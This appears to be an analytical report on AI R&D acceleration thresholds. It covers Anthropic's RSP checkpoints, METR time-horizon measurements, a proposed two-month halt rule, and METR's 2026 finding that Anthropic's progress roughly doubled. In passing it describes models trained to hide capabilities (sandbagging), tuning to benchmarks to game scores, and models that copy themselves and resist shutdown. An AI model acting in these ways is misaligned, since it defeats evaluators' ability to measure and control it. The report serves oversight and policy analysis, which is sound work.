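Anthropic's policy already had a checkpoint measured in hours in October 2024, before METR had published its horizon method. The checkpoint was software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. According to the policy text quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic thought such skills might precede both automated research and models that earn their own money and run copies of themselves that are hard to shut down.

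When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic only had to start testing for the research thresholds directly. It did not have to withdraw the model or slow it down. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also aimed to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to it, by that point.

The date Anthropic's models passed depends on how an evaluator reads the clause. By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed by November 2025 at a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 probably reached the two-hour end of the range at 80% in February 2026, though it narrowly missed the pass mark on Anthropic's own test. The strictest reading requires 80% success on eight-hour tasks. At the usual ratio between 80% and 50% horizons, this takes a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, which is longer than METR can reliably measure. Reasonable readings of the clause therefore range from a two-hour horizon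 to a 48-hour one, even though it appears to give a number.

Better data would have helped a little. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Solving one more of those tasks raises the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points.

Anthropic also changed the tests behind the number. In a statement quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it said it had replaced the placeholder tasks named in its first policy with ones it considered a stronger test of the same two to eight hours. It acknowledged that the old text could be read as requiring a policy change first. The new tasks may well have been an improvement, but changing the tasks can make a threshold in hours easier or harder to reach even though the number stays the same.

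By the time models were close to passing the checkpoint, passing it had little effect. The ASL-3 security measures had been in place since Claude Opus 4, and models had nearly saturated Anthropic's tests for the research thresholds themselves. The checkpoint had been useful while models clearly failed it. After that, its only use was to show that Anthropic had to answer harder questions, which the company did using a staff survey.

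### Halting at two months

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the May 2026 criticism of OpenAI's Critical level, proposes a number with a much larger consequence. Developers would halt when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, as judged by independent bodies. The figure is based on the critic's guess that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS accepts. The critic admits that it is "somewhat arbitrary" but mainly wants companies to commit to something concrete before they know the result.

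A numerical threshold has a real advantage, because a company that has promised to halt at a given time horizon can't decide afterwards that the latest improvement was less than a generation. But the proposal doesn't specify whether its two-month horizon means working time or time around the clock, and the difference changes when the threshold would be reached by more than half a year. METR counts a month as 167 hours of work, so two months come to 334 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours takes 4.4 doublings, or about 15 months at the critic's rate of one doubling every three and a half months. If two months means 1,440 hours around the clock, it would take about 23 months, which is closer to the roughly two years the critic expected.

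METR would also need a suite of much longer tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2025), covering that autumn, said that most of its tasks took people eight hours or less and that it was building longer ones. Its current suite still has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. Timing three people on each of 30 two-month tasks would take about 30,000 hours of skilled work, twelve times as much as all the human attempts behind the original study. METR could use estimates instead, as it does for most of its long tasks, but a company told to halt could then challenge them.

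Money wouldn't solve all of this, because it isn't clear what a two-month task is. In its January note, METR warns that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". All its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes a person months involves other people. A very long horizon could mean that a model can do a long project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do one entirely alone. METR says there is no right answer as to which it means, since none of its tasks includes a conversation with a person.

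The threshold also depends on what counts as one task. METR doesn't treat a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or models could do them in parallel. A research paper is partly like that. If hundreds of copies of a model can share the experiments, a company might produce the paper with a model whose horizon is far below two months, and the halt would come too late. The halt could also come too early, because a model might reach a two-month horizon on software while still showing poor research judgment, which Kirgis and colleagues found in the agents they tested. If the worry is that models can write good papers, asking reviewers to judge their papers would test that more directly than timing software tasks.

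### Pressure on the measure

If a score can halt a company's main business, the company has a reason to keep the score low, and it could do so by testing the model with an unsuitable scaffold. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with two hours and 42 minutes with METR's own. METR suspected that Codex was designed for different work, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to lower the result. But because the scaffold can change the result this much, a halt rule would have to name the scaffold or require the evaluator to try several.

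A company could also train a model to hide what it can do. METR found no sign of this in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but described its evidence on the question as weak. It relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and did not verify it.

Competition, by contrast, makes companies want high scores, and they can train a model on any task that a program can grade. METR concedes in its January note that to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real performance, it would have to build more realistic training environments than the companies do. A developer's models might therefore reach two months on METR's tasks long before they could do two months of real research. Keeping the tasks secret reduces the problem, but the developer can still train on similar ones.

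Independent evaluation would help with deliberate understatement, but METR's current arrangements fall well short of what the proposal needs. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

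Two further problems are that METR normally needs at least one to two weeks to measure a horizon and that it doesn't measure every important model. It lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon. While METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned it on 12 November that a bug might have affected the test version. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November. A body with the power to halt development would need access during training, enough staff to test every leading model, and the right to publish without permission.

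### Why a longer horizon need not mean faster research

Fithian mentions the researcher Steinhardt's comparison of METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped to direct climate policy. A halt at a two-month horizon would use the chart much like a limit on carbon dioxide. The comparison shows why a single public number is attractive, but a long horizon doesn't itself speed up research the way carbon dioxide causes warming. The important measure is how much human work remains when researchers use the model.

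METR's January note explains why that work may not fall as horizons grow. Suppose researchers step in ten times during a project, for half an hour each time. With a better model, they step in only five times, but its mistakes are more complicated and each takes an hour to sort out. They spend five hours either way. To turn a horizon into a speed-up, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves. METR suggests getting this from detailed logs or screen recordings, which only the companies have for their own research.

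### Several indicators instead of one

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because no single one tracks automation perfectly. They propose 14 metrics, which cover the share of research done by AI, how fast AI progresses and how well people can oversee it. Some measure capability, through evaluations and randomized comparisons of people with and without AI. Others concern what happens inside a company, such as how often it uses AI for high-stakes decisions, how many defects in AI-written work get past review, and what AI systems have permission to do.

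The metrics are most useful where one makes up for another's weakness. A high benchmark score might reflect training on similar tasks, and staff might exaggerate their gains. Neither explanation is enough if researchers also spend much less time on experiments and a growing share of the budget goes to chips rather than salaries. Some combinations of metrics also point to a danger that a time horizon would not show. Chan and colleagues would be worried if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work, even if research was no faster.

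METR made a similar suggestion in its review of Anthropic's Risk Report. It recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on the various inputs to research, which might give earlier warning than a staff survey. Companies may not want competitors to see such figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals.

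However, Chan and colleagues propose metrics but do not set levels at which a company must act. Someone who wants a threshold has to choose a level for each metric and a rule for combining them, and the rule greatly affects the error rates. Suppose five indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of detecting a real acceleration. If their errors are independent and one indicator is enough for a "yes", the system detects nearly every real acceleration but gives a false alarm 41% of the time. If three are needed, false alarms fall below 1%, but the system misses about one real acceleration in six. Real indicators would do worse, because their errors are related. For example, if a company gives all its staff a new coding tool, its surveys, time records and code output may change together without any improvement in its research.

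Another approach is to look at how a company uses its models. Jackson, who directs AI security research at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Jackson is looking for a dividing line, whereas Chan and colleagues treat automation as a matter of degree, from suggesting hypotheses to running the whole process.

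Asking about configurations reveals how a company uses a model, which no score for the model alone can capture. A company might use a model to write code that engineers review, or let the same model choose experiments, train its successor and decide whether the successor is good enough to take over. The model's horizon is the same in both cases, but only in the second could the process continue without people. The permission lists and records of high-stakes decisions that Chan and colleagues recommend would help an outsider distinguish the two cases. However, a company could cross a line based on use alone in an afternoon by changing a model's permissions. A capability test gives some warning that crossing it has become possible.

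### What a number can settle

A numerical threshold lets a company fix the task suite, success rate, scaffold and treatment of cheating before it knows what verdict they will produce, and while no product launch depends on them. This is very useful given the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. But someone still has to judge whether the chosen level corresponds to the danger, and METR's argument about checking time shows that much of that judgment has nothing to do with hours. A company also cannot fix every choice in advance. The treatment of cheating seemed like a detail in 2025, but by June 2026 it could decide whether a model fell above or below a 40-hour threshold.

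A number is therefore safer as a trigger for an investigation than for a halt. If a horizon above 40 hours under at least one reasonable treatment of the data obliged a company to let outsiders measure its pace of research, a false alarm would mean some weeks of work and some loss of privacy. GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered that requirement in June. If the same number stopped development, the company would have a strong reason to dispute the 71-hour estimate and insist on the 11-hour one.

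## The 1.97 estimate and Anthropic's verdicts of August to November 2026

Anthropic's acceleration clause sets its threshold at a doubled pace of progress. In the second half of 2026, the company's estimates were too close to that threshold for any measurement to place them clearly above or below it. Anthropic said publicly in August that it was below the threshold, then announced in November that it had met it, one day after publishing a verdict that its newest model did not.

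### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July, a week after the current wording of the threshold took effect. Anthropic said its researchers were working much faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI, and that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) judges that it did so with less conviction than before because models had saturated its best tests.

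METR read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Leading indicators are measures that should move before the overall pace does, and METR (2026) had asked Anthropic in May to report more of them.

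The arithmetic supports METR. In one year, a company working at 1.97 times its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in 23.6 months, compared with 24 months at exactly twice the pace. The difference is about 11 days of progress, which nobody could detect. "Not yet by a factor of 2" described the central estimate accurately, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.5. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, and an estimate of 1.97 would not have been enough.

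The August verdict is also hard to reconcile with the word "expect" in the threshold, which covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. If the pace in July was 1.97 times the old one, Anthropic only had to expect a slight further rise for the threshold to be met. Its best defense is that it believed the estimate was too high, so the true pace may have been further from double.

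In November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

### Models the public could not see

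Part of the August evidence concerned models that Anthropic had not released. One of them, called Model 2, was for internal use only, and the company had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

How far Model 2 leads Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, which he equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left some general skills out of Model 2 because it built the model for internal work. If so, the index understates Model 2's contribution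 to research, and a company could speed up its research with little change in the measure it uses to detect a speed-up.

Anthropic published its next verdict on 1 September, with Claude Mythos 5.1, and again rated the risk from automated research as low. Its reasons were that the model was "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and that its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". METR's test results were consistent with this assessment. The first reason is good evidence on the full-substitution test. The second is weak evidence about a doubling, because a model can be on trend even when the trend itself has become twice as steep.

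### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR ran its own investigation from 12 August, two days before the Risk Report came out, to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

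Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Those dates allowed METR to put a model that never went on sale on the same timeline as the public ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access.

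On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and some of the team did not share it. METR also said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Newspaper readers got a shorter version, such as the statement in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

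There are several estimates behind the headline:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Leading indicator from the private August document | 1.97 |
| Judgment of most of METR's team in October | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 |

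The index figure compares two slopes, as Anthropic's own April calculation did. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post with alternative versions of METR's graph, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 puts the earlier trend at about 15 points a year.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the estimate, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models to include and the method of building the index. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the underlying tasks is distributed. The harder the hardest tasks are assumed to be relative to the rest, the more ability a model must have gained to solve them, and the steeper the recent slope. Changing this assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally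 well.

Even with the narrower interval, it is unclear whether the pace has doubled. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.9 with an upper limit of 2.8 means there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later speed-up look larger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models the better guide to real progress. Which explanation is right matters greatly for the verdict, because 1.4 is far short of a doubling.

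### A jump or a steeper trend

In June, Anthropic had explained the spring's fast progress as a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models are the main new evidence against that explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could still support it, but argues that when the internal models are included, the points keep rising too steeply for a single jump.

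dprkay's graphs suggest a compromise. A jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the data quite well. On that reading AI progress has sped up, but by clearly less than a factor of 2. It is one reader's refit of a published graph, made with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't rule out METR's interpretation. But both curves pass close to the same points, and the verdict on a doubling would differ between them.

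The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Anthropic's clause guards against this by comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped significantly, whereas METR compared it with a 19-month period. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above the average for that period, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

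### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim in April that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

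One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster pace. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life" there.

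The 80% figure matters because Anthropic's clause also compares progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times its old pace. Actual progress would then be about 1.7 times the rate without AI (2 divided by 1.2). To be double that rate, it would have to reach 2.4 times the old pace. METR's central estimates therefore fall short of this part of the clause if the evaluator counts only what has already happened.

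This may also help explain how Anthropic could say "not yet by a factor of 2" when METR found that progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it, while METR compared 2026 with earlier years.

### The redactions

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the material it could not publish included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

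Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its responsible scaling officer, wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own research. That is a serious reason, since publishing such methods could bring about the danger that the threshold is meant to warn of. But it doesn't explain why a government or a second evaluator couldn't see the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

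Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence supports a stronger case than the public index does. It may, since METR found much of that evidence more informative, but much of it was also ambiguous, so some of it might not raise the estimate.

Bot Mutiny's account includes two details relevant to the assessment's independence. One member of METR's team had been discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion on it. METR disclosed both, and pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future by criticizing redactions.

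### Three statements in nine days

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required a prospectus telling investors about its business and risks. On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch its current models had not reached the threshold.

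METR's findings came out three days later. On 6 November, Cotra compared them with the policy's text and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra also called the findings the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project, had not seen the unredacted version and was giving a personal opinion.

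On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its prospectus again to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner). It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

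| Date | Anthropic's position | What it judged |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Research is faster, but not by a factor of 2 | The company's research up to mid-July |
| 1 September | Effect on research is in line with current trends | Mythos 5.1 |
| 2 November | May imminently meet the threshold | Future models |
| 9 November | Not met, with uncertainty | Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Met | Future models and the company's overall pace |

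Zinner thinks the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The wording of the threshold supports this, because a company's progress usually doubles through several generations of models, and a system card covers only one of them. Anthropic's staff may also be using stronger models than the one it has released. Mythos 5.2 could then fall short of the threshold even if the company's overall research pace had doubled.

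Anthropic could also have moved from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days without any change in its models, by becoming somewhat more confident in a forecast. The threshold is met once Anthropic expects future models to double the pace, rather than merely considers it possible. METR's publication alone is unlikely to have made Anthropic more confident, because Anthropic must have seen the text beforehand to redact it.

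The "no" verdict on Mythos 5.2 still has a problem. If the pace of progress had already doubled by October, mostly because of AI, then the models in use before October were enough to double it. Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's newest public model and presumably at least as useful as most of them. To keep the "no", Anthropic has to argue that the speed-up came from stronger unreleased models, or that the observed pace had not quite doubled. Both arguments are believable, but they lead to different conclusions about how dangerous the public model is. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, and discussed the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for the risks from automated research.

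Cotra's "already" is also debatable, because Cotra's summary of the clause omits the comparison with a world without AI's help. With that comparison, METR's central figures support a pace close to the threshold but not above it. The case for a yes is much stronger if expected future acceleration counts. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. That finding also supports the clause's last condition, that even greater acceleration seems likely. Anthropic's decision to base its determination partly on future models therefore fits the evidence better than a claim that the doubling had already happened.

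Mowshowitz had expected an acceleration of about this size. He recalled that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 times in the card for a model in its smaller Haiku series. He was more surprised that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

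### The same finding at OpenAI or Google DeepMind

Had OpenAI or Google DeepMind found the same thing about its own research, the verdicts would have been different again.

| Clause | What METR found at Anthropic | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Researchers test many ideas they would once have skipped | Yes |
| OpenAI: Critical, fivefold pace | About twice the old pace | No |
| OpenAI: Critical, superhuman researcher | AI can't yet make major contributions alone to the most important parts of training | No |
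| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Staff use the models, and the pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI | Arguably yes |
| Google DeepMind: automation | People still do essential parts of the research | No, unless one routine team is enough |

OpenAI's High level is the easiest to apply. The researcher who used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to implement could have handed that work to a good research engineer. Even if hiring caused more of the speed-up than METR believes, this kind of help could still match that of the hypothetical assistant in OpenAI's definition.

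The fivefold indicator is just as clearly not met. In OpenAI's example, a step that took 20 weeks in 2024 would have to take four, but at twice the pace it would take ten. Even METR's highest figures are only around three. The difference in baselines is unlikely to change the result. OpenAI compares with 2024, while METR's earlier period runs to October 2025. An acceleration of 1.9 would count as fivefold only if progress in 2024 had been 38% as fast as the average over METR's whole earlier period.

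OpenAI would still have to forecast future capabilities, because it requires extra safeguards during development for a model it expects to reach Critical. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A company that found this convincing would have to prepare for Critical now, even though its observed speedup was far below fivefold. Cotra's extrapolation assumes that each gain in speed will lead to another, which a single year of data can't establish.

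For Google DeepMind's acceleration level, the main question is whether "substantially" includes a doubling, and it is hard to see how it couldn't. METR's lowest plausible figure, 1.3, would be more debatable. The level refers to use that has already sped up progress, so an evaluator can't rely on a forecast, as Anthropic did. It is also unclear whose progress has to accelerate. If Google DeepMind means progress at its own company, a finding of about two would be more relevant. If it means AI progress in general, the figure of 1.4 for all developers is more relevant, though it doesn't identify which company's models were responsible.

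Given the same finding, Google DeepMind could thus have had to write a safety case for its model, while OpenAI could have had to do little more than the security and reporting it already required for its other High verdicts.

### What the determination obliged Anthropic to do

Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down, because its promise to delay depends on how it compares with its competitors. A clear lead over all of them is one condition that would trigger the promise, but such a lead would have been hard to establish from public models, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were both among the leaders in Epoch AI's test of its own office work. The companies' unreleased models could be further apart, but outsiders can't see those.

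The threshold comes with the security projects, record-keeping and checks on models that Anthropic had planned in February, but protection against state-level attackers is only a recommendation.

The firmest duty is to show an outside reviewer any important parts of a Risk Report that Anthropic withholds, if the report covers a model above the threshold. METR had already read a private version of the August report before the determination. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review but had not used it. A yes verdict can make voluntary access like METR's mandatory. But the duty applies only to a model above the threshold, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was below it. Anthropic based its determination on future models and the company's overall pace. Read literally, the duty might not begin until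 Anthropic names a model that has crossed the threshold.

The determination would have had much greater consequences for Anthropic a year earlier. By Karnofsky's account, declaring AI R&D-5 crossed at that time would have forced the company to pause or slow down alone. By November 2026, it could announce a doubling to investors without having to do either.

Mowshowitz had described the wider pattern in August. He said he takes safety policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed the threshold even if it hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release. He would still prefer that they honor a threshold even when they believe a case shouldn't count, because such a commitment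 is meant to settle the response before a company has a release to hurry out.
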